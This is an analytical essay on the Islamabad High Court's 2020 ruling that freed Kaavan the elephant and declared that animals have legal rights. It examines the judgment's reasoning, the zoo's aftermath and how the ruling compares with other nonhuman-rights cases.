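# The Kaavan elephant ruling (Islamabad, 2020) as a precedent for nonhuman legal rights

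## What happened to Kaavan, and what did the court order?

Kaavan is a male Asian elephant who spent 35 years in Marghazar Zoo, a public zoo in Islamabad, Pakistan. On 21 May 2020, in a judgment by Chief Justice Athar Minallah, the Islamabad High Court held that animals have legal rights. It ordered the authorities to send Kaavan and all the zoo's other animals to sanctuaries. Kaavan has lived in a sanctuary in Cambodia since November 2020. Animal-rights lawyers treat the case as a precedent for nonhuman rights.

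The ruling's value as a precedent depends on the distinctions between legal rights, moral status and sentience, which everyday speech blurs. A legal right is a claim that the law recognises and that someone else has a duty to respect. A being has moral status if its interests count morally for its own sake. A company has legal rights, though few people think it matters for its own sake, and an animal may matter a great deal even where the law gives it no claim. Many philosophers tie moral status to sentience, the capacity to have experiences that feel good or bad, such as pleasure and pain. Much of the evidence about the zoo concerned sentience.

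### Conditions at the zoo

Sri Lanka's government gave Kaavan to Pakistan in 1985, when he was a year old. According to *Islamabad Wildlife Management Board Versus Metropolitan Corporation Islamabad* (Minallah, 2020), the zoo kept him chained in a small enclosure for more than three decades. He was alone after his only companion, a female named Saheli, died in 2012. He swayed constantly and bobbed his head against the wall of his shed.

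The city's wildlife board told the court that Kaavan's swaying, which visitors took for a performance, was severe stereotypic behaviour, a movement that an animal keeps repeating with no evident purpose. It is common in captive animals and usually points to poor conditions, past or present. The board thought that Kaavan might also have neurological problems. Minallah inferred "loneliness, distress and suffering" from the movements, but the court had other evidence too. Kaavan's toenails were split and overgrown, and his diet was inadequate. In July 2019 the zoo began disciplinary proceedings against his keepers for allegedly stealing his food. In March 2020 he spent a cold night in the dry moat around his enclosure because nobody was there to get him out.

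The court also asked WWF-Pakistan, the national branch of the conservation organisation, to nominate an outside expert. Uzma Khan inspected the zoo as amicus curiae, an adviser to the court who represents neither side. She reported that it held 878 animals: 89 mammals of 15 species, 769 birds of 38 species and 20 reptiles of three. The two brown bears lived on bare concrete without shade, the lions were visibly malnourished, and the marsh crocodile could hardly move in its cage. Many birds had nowhere to perch.

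### Who sued whom

The lead petitioner was the Islamabad Wildlife Management Board, a state body. Its founding statute dates from 1979, but the government set up the board only after the same High Court told it to in 2014. The main respondent was the Metropolitan Corporation Islamabad, the city government, which had run the zoo since 2016. A good part of the judgment is about which of the two should have been in charge. The corporation relied on a local-government law that lets a city maintain a zoo with the government's prior approval, but its lawyers could not produce that approval. Minallah held that the wildlife statute prevailed in any case because it was the more specific law, and that the board should have charge of the zoo. He complained that everyone except the board and some private individuals seemed more interested in controlling the zoo than in the animals.

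The petition had private support from Free the Wild, the singer Cher's charity, which had hired the Islamabad advocate Owais Awan in 2019 to fight for Kaavan in court. The Nonhuman Rights Project, an American litigation group, explained this when it published Awan's *Owais Awan on the Legal Fight for Kaavan's Freedom*.

Kaavan was not a party to the case. The board brought it, so the court could hear it without deciding whether an elephant has standing, which is the entitlement to bring a claim before a court. Ordinarily, only a legal person can have standing. A legal person is an entity that the law treats as able to hold rights or duties, though theorists dispute how many it must hold. It need not be human. The city corporation is a legal person because its statute allows it to own property, sue and be sued.

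The petitioners asked the court to direct officials to move Kaavan. Minallah cited his power to issue mandamus, a court order that makes a public authority do what the law requires, and his matching power to forbid what the law does not permit. The choice of remedy mattered because a request for habeas corpus, a court order used to test whether a person's detention is lawful, immediately raises the question of whether the animal is a person. Lawyers for captive animals in other countries have often made that request.

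The judgment also disposed of other petitions. One concerned a black bear whose handlers had made it dance, with a rope through its muzzle and its teeth pulled out. A man who said he had bought the bear asked to join the case, but he had no permit valid in Islamabad, and the court had already let the board take the bear to a sanctuary at Balkasar. Another petition challenged the killing of stray dogs. Awan describes a "dog shooting squad" in the corporation's sanitation department that shot healthy dogs in public.

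The court heard the case on 25 April 2020 and announced its judgment on 21 May. Some accounts date the ruling to April, including Pallotta's *After Groundbreaking Animal Rights Ruling, Islamabad High Court Continues to Affirm Original*, an update for the Animal Legal Defense Fund in the United States. The May date is correct because Minallah (2020) himself used it in *Islamabad Wildlife Management Board Vs Metropolitan Corporation Islamabad*, a later order in the same case.

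### The orders

The judgment ends with fifteen declarations and directions. The court declared that the zoo could not meet its animals' needs, and that their treatment broke both the wildlife statute and the Prevention of Cruelty to Animals Act of 1890. The directions that Minallah built on these findings were mostly addressed to the board:

- It had to arrange Kaavan's move to a suitable sanctuary, in Pakistan or abroad, within 30 days, preferably with the consent of Sri Lanka's high commissioner.
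- It had to move the remaining animals to "their respective sanctuaries" within 60 days of receiving a certified copy of the judgment.
- It had to take over the zoo at once, with the corporation's help.
- It could bring in no new animals until a reputable international body had certified that the zoo could provide for the behavioural, social and physiological needs of each species.
- Until the animals left, the climate change minister and the board's members were jointly and severally liable for the welfare of each one, so that any of them could have to answer for the whole.

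On smaller matters, the court left the dancing bear in its sanctuary, told the board to write a humane policy on stray dogs, and suggested that schools teach what Islam says about the care of animals. It also let two officials off a contempt charge, although the chief justice was satisfied that somebody had tried to frustrate an earlier order. He thought the two had not acted on their own and were the only officials who had shown the animals any empathy.

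The court ordered all the animals removed from the zoo but allowed it to reopen with outside certification. Pallotta writes that the court ordered the zoo shut down, which was the effect but goes further than the orders did. The court also did not define "sanctuary", which later proved important.

### The relocation

Kaavan was still in Islamabad when the 30 days ran out. A contempt petition was filed against officials of the climate change ministry and the board, and the court disposed of it in July after they undertook to send him to Cambodia. Pakistan has no wild elephants and no elephant sanctuary. An expert committee had recommended the Cambodia Wildlife Sanctuary, and the board agreed, subject to a health check. According to Dawn's *Home of a wild animal is its natural habitat* (2020), Free the Wild undertook to pay for the vets, the crate and the transport. The court asked for weekly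 progress reports. In the same order, it discussed when captivity can be justified and noted with satisfaction that the crocodile had gone to a sanctuary near Sukkur, in Sindh province.

Kaavan left on 29 November 2020, just over six months after the judgment. According to the charity Elephant Nature Park, a Russian cargo plane flew him to Siem Reap, with a technical stop in Mumbai, and he travelled on by road. The American businessman Eric Margolis and the animal welfare group Four Paws shared the cost with Cher's charity, according to CBS News' *Cher helps Kaavan the lonely elephant find a new life*. The two brown bears, Suzie and Bubloo, went to a sanctuary in Jordan in December. The court described this as a temporary home until Pakistan could build a suitable place for them.

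Other animals fared worse than Kaavan. In the last week of July, the zoo's lion and lioness were due to go to a private wildlife breeding farm in Kasur, near Lahore. Caretakers lit a fire inside the cage to drive them out, and somebody filmed it. The two animals died two days apart. Hussain (2020), in *Two lions suffocate in botched zoo transfer*, blamed untrained caretakers at the zoo. According to an Associated Press report in The Washington Times (2020), the board's chairman, Anis Rehman, said that the pair were healthy when the board handed them to the farm's staff, and that the first explanation he received was hot and humid weather. Ostriches also died. The climate change ministry opened an inquiry and attributed the deaths to careless relocation, shoddy management and poor feeding, according to Arab News.

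A later investigation, The Express Tribune's *Deaths, lies and videotape*, counted 12 deaths from the hurried transfers in the heat of June and July. Rab Nawaz, a senior director at WWF-Pakistan, called the 60-day order "an impossible task in an impossible time frame". Technology Times' *Actual story of Islamabad Marghazar Zoo animals* (2020) reported that the board believed its members would face contempt proceedings if they missed the deadline. The deadline does not excuse setting a fire in a lion's cage, but it was probably partly to blame for the deaths, because more time would have allowed cooler weather and better-trained staff.

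The court blamed officials rather than itself. Two months earlier, it had made the climate change minister and the board answerable for every animal. At a hearing on 7 August, it asked why those responsible should not go into the cages themselves. Mavra Bari reported for the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle that the court intended to proceed against the minister, the prime minister's climate adviser, the ministry's secretary and officials of the board.

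Many more animals went missing. The News International's *Tainted sanctuaries* put the number at up to 513 out of 917. That figure appears to be 917 minus the 404 animals that, according to The Express Tribune's *The year Marghzar Zoo fell from grace*, were left when the board took control in July. If so, the animals went missing before the board began moving any, and the relocation did not cause their loss. It is harder to establish when they disappeared. Malay Mail (2024) carried an agency report that hundreds of animals on the zoo's inventory had vanished over the years. But Khan's report gave a figure of 878 animals during the litigation. Unless she took that figure from the zoo's register, more than 400 disappeared between her inspection and July 2020. Officials feared that the missing animals had been neglected or stolen.

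The board had moved 363 of the remaining 404 animals by mid-August, when it suspended transfers because of the lions' deaths. Most of the birds went to a bird park elsewhere in Islamabad, and several other animals, including nilgai (a large antelope), went to the breeding farm in Kasur, according to Technology Times. This is hard to reconcile with Pallotta's description of the case as the liberation of hundreds of animals from exploitative confinement, which relies on the figure of 878. Kaavan, the bears and the crocodile went to places that fit the ordinary idea of a sanctuary, but most of the others seem to have moved from one kind of captivity to another.

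### Kaavan and the zoo site since 2020

Kaavan's physical health recovered fairly quickly. After a year, a spokesman for Cambodia's environment ministry said that Kaavan was bulkier and had better colour and healthier toenails, according to The Star's *Lonely elephant Kaavan now enjoying its new lease of life in Cambodia* (2021). He has a 30-acre forest with ponds, according to Elephant Nature Park's *Former world's loneliest elephant Kaavan with a new lease of life*.

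Finding company has been harder. In The Phnom Penh Post's *Kaavan seeks solace among new herd Kulen sanctuary*, the head of the sanctuary's organisation said that nearly three years after the move, Kaavan was friendly towards two local females but had not joined their herd. Wild adult bulls live mostly apart from female herds, so this may be less of a failure than it sounds. Elephant Nature Park's *Kaavan's Beautiful Life at Cambodia Wildlife Sanctuary* reported that he had "adjusted very well" after more than three years. These reports come largely from people with a stake in the move's success, and there are fewer of them after that.

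The zoo never reopened. In December 2020 the climate change ministry began turning it into a wildlife conservation centre (Global Voices, *After years of protests the Islamabad Zoo will convert into an animal*, 2020). By July 2026 the site was the Margallah Wildlife Rescue Centre, which the wildlife board oversees. Its staff treat birds with heatstroke and take in bears and monkeys that private owners have abused (Dawn, *Wildlife rescuers help birds hit with dehydration, heatstroke survive Pakistan's hotter summers*, 2026).

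Islamabad may nevertheless get another large collection of captive animals. The Capital Development Authority, which ran the old zoo until 2016, unveiled plans for a safari park in June 2026 (Khattak, 2026, *Location Finalized for Pakistan's First World Class Wildlife Safari Park*). By December it had approved a 450-acre National Wildlife Park in the Malpur area for about 6,000 animals of 400 species, at a cost of 22.4 billion rupees. WWF-Pakistan objected, citing Kaavan's case (Prokerala, 2026, *Another 'torture chamber' in the making*). The 2020 judgment is of limited help to the park's opponents because its ban on new animals covers only Marghazar Zoo. For any other zoo in the capital, Minallah told the board only to inspect the animals' treatment and act "in accordance with law".

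## Why did the court say that animals have legal rights?

Minallah asked outright whether animals have legal rights and answered yes, "without any hesitation". His reasons take up about three pages near the end of the judgment, after nearly thirty pages on earlier cases, religion, the cruelty laws and the constitution. He gave three different grounds for protecting animals: they are alive, they can suffer, and human beings depend on them. Put in order, the argument of Minallah runs like this:

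1. A legal right can be a natural right, meaning one said to exist whether or not any legislature has granted it, or a right that the law creates or recognises. Minallah took this from Black's Law Dictionary, a standard American reference work.
2. Rights stem from being alive. This is true of human rights and of the rights in the constitution.
3. Animals are alive and sentient, so they have natural rights. Each has a right to an environment that meets its behavioural, social and physiological needs, a right to respect, and a right not to be tortured or unnecessarily killed.
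4. The Prevention of Cruelty to Animals Act 1890 recognises an animal's natural right not to suffer unnecessarily.
5. Cruelty to animals also infringes the human right to life, which Article 9 of the constitution guarantees.
6. The state must therefore protect animals, and a court can use mandamus to make officials do so.

The dictionary is weak support for the ruling. Minallah quoted two editions, and they define legal rights differently. The sixth lists natural rights among legal rights, so an animal's natural rights would already be legal rights and the 1890 cruelty Act would add nothing. The eleventh, as he quoted it, has only a right "related to or recognized by law", so animals would have only the legal rights that Pakistani law recognises. An article for the American Bar Association adopts the newer definition and explains that the animals' natural rights became legal rights because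 the Act codified them. This is the better reading, since an American dictionary cannot make natural rights part of Pakistani law. But it also gives animals fewer legal rights, because the Act, as Minallah described it, is about unnecessary pain and suffering, and he cited nothing in it that entitles an animal to respect or to a suitable environment.

### Life or sentience

Minallah wrote, "Life, therefore, is the premise of the existence of a right." Taken literally, this gives rights to plants too, because he had already written that life includes all its forms, "whether a breathing animal or a plant".

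Pallotta, in *Islamabad High Court Holds that Animals Have Legal Rights*, argues that the rights seem to come from being alive and sentient together, because Minallah repeatedly mentions sentience and living "beings". JURIST's *The Islamabad High Court Is Protecting the Legal Rights of Animals* (2021) also treats sentience as the ground. Many philosophers would prefer this, since how people treat a being matters to it if it can suffer. But Minallah wrote that a living being has rights "because of the gift of 'life'", and only afterwards added that animals are sentient. In *Recognising the legal rights of animals in Pakistan* (2020), Awan, who argued the case, and Teale interpret him as basing the rights on being alive.

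Perhaps being alive gives something rights, and its nature, including whether it can feel, determines which rights it has. A plant could then have no right against suffering, though it might have a right to the conditions it needs. This reading fits the text, but it still gives plants rights, and Minallah gave no rule for weighing those rights against anyone else's.

The judge does not seem to mind that his reasoning could extend to plants. *Guardians for the Voiceless* (Waheedi, 2026) reports that he described applying it to flora and ecosystems in a lecture at Harvard Law School. A lecture given almost six years later cannot settle what the judgment decided, but it makes the remark about plants harder to dismiss as a slip. He has not abandoned sentience as a reason either. In January 2025, according to *Dawn*, he spoke of elephants having emotions and feelings similar to those of humans.

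Minallah also offered no argument that human rights stem from life rather than from, say, reason or the ability to make choices. He wrote that a thing without life has no rights, although the city corporation has some. Presumably he meant inherent rights, not those that a legislature grants.

Courts have refused rights to animals because animals cannot bear duties. On this point, Minallah wrote that an infant, a comatose person or a "mentally challenged person is not different to an animal". This is a crude and wrong description of people, but it works better as an answer to the point about duties, because a baby has no legal duties and nobody concludes that it has no rights. Philosophers call this the argument from marginal cases. Pallotta compares it with Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* (1975), although Singer's own theory is about interests and does not depend on rights.

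Opponents usually reply that infants belong to a species whose members can normally bear duties. Defenders then ask why the treatment of one being should depend on what others of its kind can do. Minallah did not pursue the dispute, and went on to say that nobody was asking for animals to have the same rights as humans. The comparison with infants removes one objection to animal rights, but it does not help establish which rights animals have.

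### The Quran, the hadith and Article 31

Minallah's phrase "the gift of life" is religious. He held that torturing an animal or killing it unnecessarily is wrong partly because it shows disrespect to the Creator. He concluded that Islam forbids people to harm animals unnecessarily, drawing on the Quran and on the hadith, the reported sayings and acts of the Prophet Muhammad. In one hadith, a man climbs down a well to fetch water for a thirsty dog, and the Prophet confirms that such kindness is rewarded. In another, God will question anyone who kills a sparrow that did not deserve it.

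Minallah linked Islamic teaching to the law through Article 31 of the constitution, which requires the state to take steps to enable Muslims to live by the principles of Islam. As Teale and Awan explain his reasoning, mistreating animals is inconsistent with good Muslim practice, so a state that must support that practice must also protect animals. On its own, the link is weak. Article 31 is one of the constitution's principles of policy. According to a Daily Times opinion piece about another dispute, courts cannot enforce these principles, and the clause on the Islamic way of life uses the word "enable" rather than "enforce". Minallah did not return to Article 31 in his conclusions, and he may have needed it only to justify consulting religious sources.

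Pallotta points out that several of the verses Minallah quoted concern the use of animals for food, transport and adornment, and that one describes them as subject to humans. She calls this a welfare view, on which people may use animals but must treat them decently, but she argues that welfare and rights lie on a continuum of weaker and stronger legal protection. Saeed, in *A Case for Animal Sentience in Pakistan*, reads the Quran more boldly and cites a verse in which animals "form communities like you". Minallah quoted a much milder translation of the same verse, which has "God's creature like yourself".

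Teale and Awan think that Islam was crucial to the finding and that the precedent may matter most in states founded on religious principle. But a secular court would need some other reason to treat life itself as the source of rights.

### The 1890 Act and "unnecessary" suffering

The 1890 Act makes it an offence to beat an animal, overdrive it or otherwise treat it so as to cause unnecessary pain or suffering. Minallah's case for treating this protection as a right rests on the Act's purpose, which he said was "for the benefit of the animal species". A sceptic could object that a legal duty need not create a right, since a law against defacing monuments gives the monument no claim against vandals. But a monument cannot benefit from a law in the way an animal can. Theorists who think that the job of a right is to protect its holder's interests can agree with Minallah. Those who think that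 a right-holder must be able to enforce or waive the claim will disagree, though they then have to explain how infants can have rights.

Even if the right exists, how much it protects animals depends on what counts as "unnecessary". Teale and Awan note that Minallah did not say what the word covers. According to Pallotta, people in the United States have used it to excuse almost anything customary or profitable, especially in farming. Minallah did not discuss farming, and a farmer who kills animals for food will say that the killing is necessary.

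He did show how the test applies to a zoo by weighing what the animals suffered against what the public gained, and he found that Marghazar made no "positive contribution whatsoever to the society". He added that technology now offers better ways to learn about animals, and held that courts should interpret protective statutes as widely as possible. So the word has some force. But few uses of animals are as pointless as that zoo was, and a judge who saw more value in zoos could apply the same test and allow one to stay open.

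The order of July 2020 was stricter. In the passages that Pallotta quotes, Minallah accepted that people may keep wild animals captive, but only for a "compelling reason" and subject to the "principle of proportionality". His examples were protecting abandoned animals from harm and preserving endangered species. Dawn also lists the protection of human life.

Courts generally use proportionality to judge limits on human rights. They ask whether a measure has a legitimate aim, whether it serves that aim, whether a milder measure would work, and whether the harm outweighs the good. Public entertainment is not a legitimate aim under this test, because Minallah held that wild animals are ends in themselves and not "a means for the mere entertainment of humans". The language comes from Kant, who applied it to rational beings and would have excluded elephants.

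The idea was already present in May, when Minallah called the animals' suffering disproportionate to the purpose of keeping them. Under the cruelty Act, somebody has to show that an animal's suffering is unnecessary, but the July test instead requires whoever holds a wild animal to justify holding it. This narrows the loophole considerably, but only for wild animals.

By 27 November, Minallah was writing that captivity violates animals' natural rights even in the best-equipped zoo, because only a natural habitat can meet their needs. This is hard to reconcile with the May judgment, which let Marghazar reopen if it obtained outside certification that it could meet those needs. The November order was mainly a farewell to Kaavan and settled no dispute about captivity, so the earlier rulings are better evidence of the law. Commentators sometimes treat them all as one ruling. Saeed, for instance,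 attributes a comparison of zoos with concentration camps to "the judgment", although Minallah made it in December.

### The human right to life

Minallah accepted that humans had written the constitution for themselves, and that its rights belong to a "person" or a "citizen". He based his argument for animals on Article 9, the right to life. In *Shehla Zia v. WAPDA* (1994), Pakistan's Supreme Court had interpreted "life" to include whatever people need to live with dignity, and lawyers have since relied on the case in environmental disputes. Minallah reasoned that humans cannot survive without wildlife, so neglecting animals threatens the human right to life. He also cited research linking cruelty to animals with violent crime.

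The ecological argument is a good one for protecting species and habitats, but it does not apply to Kaavan. He lived alone in a city zoo, in a country with no wild elephants, so he played no part in a wild ecosystem, and sending him to Cambodia did nothing to help Pakistanis survive. The research on violence fits the facts of the case better, but a link between cruelty and crime does not show that chaining this elephant endangered anyone's life. Minallah nevertheless held, in what Pallotta calls "remarkably sweeping language", that cruelty to a captive animal infringes the human right to life.

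Minallah's precedents were also weaker than they look. The Supreme Court had once ruled that permits to hunt the houbara bustard, a migratory bird, were illegal, and had discussed the right to life at length. A larger bench then set that ruling aside by four votes to one, ending the ban. Minallah still took the majority to have endorsed the earlier remarks on the right to life, which Teale and Awan say environmentalists welcomed.

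A deeper objection is that Article 9 protects animals for the sake of humans, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that animals have rights of their own. If Article 9 were the only ground for protecting Kaavan, he would have had no rights, and the zoo would have wronged the public by mistreating him. Kant similarly argued that people should avoid cruelty to animals because it dulls their sympathy for one another.

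Saeed defends the step on practical grounds. The constitution directly protects only humans, so anyone seeking constitutional protection for animals has to rely on a human right. Saeed also connects the step with One Health, the principle that the welfare of people, animals and the environment is interdependent. Article 9 is useful as a fallback for judges who do not believe in animal rights, but it does not turn an animal's right into a constitutional one. The Lahore High Court seems to have noticed this problem. According to the American Bar Association, when the court agreed in 2021 to hear a challenge to the private ownership of exotic animals, it said that the link between animals' rights and constitutional rights needed further elaboration.

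### Property, consensus and two doubtful authorities

Minallah began his conclusions by reporting a "consensus" that an animal is not merely a thing or property. A few pages earlier he had called the zoo's animals "public property" because he was considering the criminal offence of mischief, which means damaging property and carries up to five years in prison when the victim is an elephant. The word "merely" makes the two statements consistent, since the law can treat an animal as property and still protect it for its own sake. In Lewis & Clark Law School's *Kaavan Wins Freedom!*, the Pakistani lawyer Hira Jaleel finds it unclear how animals' rights will work in practice, because the court left animals as property and gave them no way to sue in their own name.

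Minallah's claim of a consensus that animals are not merely things is doubtful. He had opened his survey of earlier cases by noting a "divergence of opinions" about whether animals have rights. The two statements can both be true, because judges who disagree about rights might all accept that animals are more than things. But the survey includes American rulings that animals lack the capacity for legal rights, and the remark that a chimpanzee is "not merely a thing" came from one judge writing separately. From Pakistan, Minallah could cite a 1994 Lahore case about two people whom the police had detained along with their cattle. The court in that case asked why the constitution should not protect animals too, but did not rule that it protects them.

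His account of Sandra, an orangutan in Buenos Aires, needs correcting. He wrote that an Argentine court granted her habeas corpus in December 2014 and that she was freed as a result. The court did call her a subject of rights, but it passed the case to the local courts and did not order her release. She did not reach her sanctuary in Florida until 2019, and Saeed cites a November 2019 CNN report on her new home.

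Minallah called the Universal Declaration of Animal Rights an important document, but it also has less standing than its name suggests. He correctly wrote that it was proclaimed in 1978 at the headquarters of UNESCO, the United Nations cultural agency, but campaigners wrote it and UNESCO never adopted it. Saeed calls it soft law, which overstates its status, because that term usually refers to non-binding texts agreed by states or international bodies. The argument for rights does not depend on Sandra or the declaration, but both made international support look stronger than it was.

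### Would the statutes have been enough?

The court could probably have made most of its orders without saying that animals have rights. Teale and Awan say that the lawyers could have argued the case on the 1890 Act but chose to test whether the law would go further. The Act covers "any domestic or captured animal", which plainly includes an elephant in a zoo. The zoo's managers had no licence under the wildlife ordinance, which lets officers confiscate animals held in breach of it. Article 199 of the constitution lets a High Court issue mandamus where no other adequate remedy exists. None of these provisions requires an animal to have rights. In the orders themselves, Minallah relied on the two statutes and did not mention rights.

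Relocation is the hardest part of the ruling to justify in this way. The cruelty Act punishes offenders, and officials could in principle have complied with it by building better enclosures. Minallah answered that the corporation had neither the resources nor the will, and that the ministry's improvements were "cosmetic".

The rights reasoning seems to have influenced the orders in one respect. Minallah's orders judged the zoo by whether it could meet the animals' "behavioural, social and physiological needs". This phrase matches his account of their natural rights but does not appear in the statutory provisions he quoted. A more cautious judge might have reached the same standard by interpreting "suffering" broadly.

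Saeed thinks that the statutes were not enough because the 1890 Act covers only physical suffering and so could not have addressed an elephant's years of solitude. SouthAsia's *Animal Rights* adds that the penalties are weak, with a maximum of a year in prison and a fine of 1,000 rupees under the wildlife ordinance. The complaint about penalties is fair, but Minallah was not sentencing anyone. Saeed's point is hard to reconcile with the judgment, in which Minallah found that Kaavan was lonely and distressed and declared that the zoo had broken the Act. He evidently thought that the Act covered mental suffering too.

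In a common-law system such as Pakistan's, the holding that animals have rights binds later courts only if the decision depended on it. Otherwise, it may persuade them, but they can ignore it. A lawyer opposing animal rights can argue that the breaches of the two statutes were enough to justify the orders, so the passages on natural rights were unnecessary. The other side can reply that the petitioners argued the point, that Minallah posed it as a question for decision, and that he issued the orders "in view of the above discussion".

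The claim that captive animals have a legal right under the 1890 Act not to suffer unnecessarily is the narrowest and the most likely to survive this dispute. The wording of the orders gives some support to a right to a suitable environment. The claim that every living being has natural rights has the least support, because Minallah could have made every order without it.

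## Did the ruling make Kaavan a legal person, and have other courts followed it?

Minallah never called Kaavan a legal person in his reasoning or his orders. Some of the people closest to the case say he did. Awan wrote that the court had recognised "the personhood and rights of nonhuman animals". In a March 2026 report on Minallah's Harvard lecture, Waheedi credited Minallah's court with being the first to declare non-human beings legal persons. Waheedi was summarising rather than quoting, so the judge may have put it differently.

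Even if the ruling made Kaavan a legal person, it was not the first to do this for an animal. Minallah's own judgment describes how an Argentine judge declared a chimpanzee named Cecilia a non-human legal person in 2016 and an Indian High Court did much the same for the entire animal kingdom in 2018.

The claim about personhood has a little more support. In his survey of foreign cases, Minallah wrote that Sandra's was the first in which a court recognised an animal "as having rights and thus its personhood". The word "thus" suggests that he thought any being with rights is a person, which would commit him to saying that Kaavan was one too. But he was describing another court's decision, and in his own conclusions he seems to avoid the question. He observed there that the writs, like constitutions, refer to persons and not to living beings, and that there are writs other than habeas corpus.

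Awan also thinks the court showed it was open to future habeas corpus petitions for animals. This seems optimistic. Minallah sympathised with the American animals whose petitions had failed, but he did not say he would have granted the petitions.

### Theories of legal personhood

Many lawyers assume that a legal person is anything that can hold rights or duties. If one right is enough, Kaavan was a person, but he had been one since he arrived in 1985, because the 1890 Act already protected him and Minallah held that the Act recognises a right. The same would be true of every other captive animal in Pakistan. On this view, the ruling created no new persons, and there is little reason to go to court for personhood.

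In *Animal Rights Before Legal Personhood*, Prall (2025) rejects the simple definition because infants have no duties and corporations lack many of the basic rights that humans have, yet both are legal persons. Prall prefers the legal philosopher Visa Kurki's "bundle theory", which treats personhood as a cluster of separate legal features, or "incidents". Some incidents are active, such as being answerable for one's actions, and others are passive, such as having basic rights and standing. An infant is a passive legal person because it has passive incidents but no active ones.

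Kaavan's legal position was weaker than an infant's. He had a right not to suffer unnecessarily and perhaps a right to a suitable environment, but he remained public property and could not sue in his own name. A guardian who sues for a child brings the child's claim, whereas the wildlife board was asserting its own powers under its statute.

Prall argues that American law should first give sentient animals basic rights to bodily integrity, some liberty and probably life, and that standing and personhood may come later. The Islamabad ruling fits the first stage fairly well.

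Other scholars would create a new category. Angela Fernandez has discussed treating animals as "quasi-persons", which courts might accept more readily than full persons. The Polish legal theorist Tomasz Pietrzykowski has proposed "non-personal subjects of law", whose one right would be to have their interests taken into account. Gulič Pirnat, in *Beyond animal welfare*, favours a model by Eva Bernet Kempers in which legal recognition comes by degrees. Any of these describes Kaavan's legal status better than "person" or "thing", although Minallah used none of them.

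An animal can gain some incidents of legal personhood without others. Reason's *Cocaine Hippos, Monkey Copyrights, and a Horse Named Justice* describes how a federal court in Ohio treated Colombian hippos, descendants of animals imported by the drug lord Pablo Escobar, as "interested persons" so that lawyers could question two experts on sterilising wildlife. The hippos gained only this small procedural power, whereas Kaavan gained rights but no procedure for enforcing them himself.

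### Rulings on other animals

Courts have reached very different results for animals in similar situations, partly because lawyers have asked them different questions.

| Animal and court | Year | Legal route | Court's ground | Declared a person? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulls (*Nagaraja*), Supreme Court of India | 2014 | Challenge to bull-taming and cart races | Cruelty law and the constitutional right to life | No | Ban, until states changed the law |
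| Sandra, orangutan, Argentine criminal appeal court | 2014 | Habeas corpus | Animals can be subjects of rights | Called a "subject of rights" | No release; case went to local courts |
| Cecilia, chimpanzee, court in Mendoza, Argentina | 2016 | Habeas corpus | Her own rights and the community's heritage | Yes | Transfer to a sanctuary in Brazil |
| Kaavan, Islamabad High Court | 2020 | Mandamus | Natural rights, cruelty law and the human right to life | No | Move to a sanctuary in Cambodia |
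| Estrellita, woolly monkey, Constitutional Court of Ecuador | 2022 | Habeas corpus | Constitutional rights of nature | No, but a holder of rights | Guidance for later cases; she had already died |
| Happy, elephant, New York Court of Appeals | 2022 | Habeas corpus | The writ protects only humans | No | Petition failed |
| Five elephants, Colorado Supreme Court | 2025 | Habeas corpus | An elephant is not a person and has no standing | No | Petition failed |
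| Five elephants, Pennsylvania Superior Court | 2026 | Habeas corpus | The habeas statute covers only a "person" | No | Petition failed |

Cecilia's case is probably the closest model for Minallah's reasoning. The judge in Mendoza, María Alejandra Mauricio, held that Cecilia's wellbeing was part of the community's heritage and therefore part of people's right to a decent environment. She added that animals have a right to live in the proper environment for their species, but that this did not mean giving them the same rights as humans. Minallah quoted her at length, and his own conclusions contain similar ideas. He did not adopt her declaration of personhood, possibly because she was ruling on a habeas corpus petition and he was not.

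The better parallel for Kaavan's relocation is the case of Sundar, an Indian elephant. According to Minallah, the Bombay High Court removed Sundar from a private owner under the public trust doctrine, by which the state holds natural resources for the public's benefit. So a court in a neighbouring country had already relocated a mistreated elephant without any theory of animal personhood.

India also shows how quickly such rulings can lose authority. Ahmad, a foreign-law specialist at the Library of Congress, traces the Indian rulings from *Nagaraja*, where the Supreme Court stopped jallikattu, a festival sport in which men try to tame a bull released into a crowd. The court held that the constitutional right to life extends to animal life where humans depend on it, and that animals have "honour and dignity". In 2018, the High Court of Uttarakhand built on this in a case about overloaded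 horses, declaring all animals legal entities with the "rights, duties, and liabilities of a living person". The same judge later repeated the declaration in a case from Haryana. It is hard to see what duties some animals, such as fish, could have. The declaration seems to have come from treating rights, duties and liabilities as inseparable parts of personhood.

The Supreme Court then retreated from this position. In May 2023 a larger bench upheld state laws that allowed jallikattu, and said that bringing bulls within the right to life would be "judicial adventurism". The court also dismissed a petition to declare animals legal entities, having earlier asked how an animal could sue. This weakens the Kaavan ruling too, because *Nagaraja* was among the strongest foreign rulings that Minallah cited. In Pakistan it was only ever persuasive authority, which courts may follow but are not bound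 by, and few judges find such a ruling persuasive once the court that issued it has backed away from it.

Ecuador's ruling in Estrellita's case has a firmer basis because the country's 2008 constitution expressly gives rights to nature, while Pakistan's does not. Ecuador's Constitutional Court held that wild animals have rights because of their role in ecosystems. Gulič Pirnat warns, however, that the rights of nature often put ecosystems ahead of individual animals. Minallah's ecological argument from the human right to life has a similar weakness.

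### Why mandamus worked for Kaavan and habeas corpus failed for Happy

Happy is an Asian elephant who had lived at the Bronx Zoo for about 45 years when her case reached New York's highest court. The Nonhuman Rights Project wanted her moved to a sanctuary and lost by five votes to two. DiFiore (2022), in *Matter of Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v Breheny*, wrote for the majority that habeas corpus protects humans "because they are humans". She gave several further reasons:

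- Animals cannot bear legal duties. Corporations can, and even they cannot use habeas corpus.
- A ruling for Happy would threaten farming, medical research and the keeping of pets, and courts would have no clear test for which species qualified.
- Habeas corpus in New York generally leads to immediate release, whereas Happy would only have exchanged one form of captivity for another.

The board in Islamabad avoided these problems by asking for mandamus, which required the court to examine officials' duties rather than an elephant's legal status. No animal was suing, so the court did not need to decide which other species could sue. It was also natural to order an authority that was keeping Kaavan unlawfully to move him to a better enclosure.

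The choice of writ only partly explains the different outcomes, because a copy of the Islamabad petition would probably have failed in New York too. Mandamus requires a public authority that has failed in a legal duty. A private organisation runs the Bronx Zoo, and the Nonhuman Rights Project did not dispute that the zoo complied with every law on elephant care. Apart from complaining that Happy had too little contact with other elephants, the project alleged no cruelty or neglect.

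Kaavan's lawyers had much better facts than Happy's, including a dilapidated zoo with no licence and a state body ready to take it over. Happy's lawyers asked whether even a lawful zoo may keep an elephant. Minallah wrote that no zoo can meet an elephant's needs, but he could have decided Kaavan's case without going that far.

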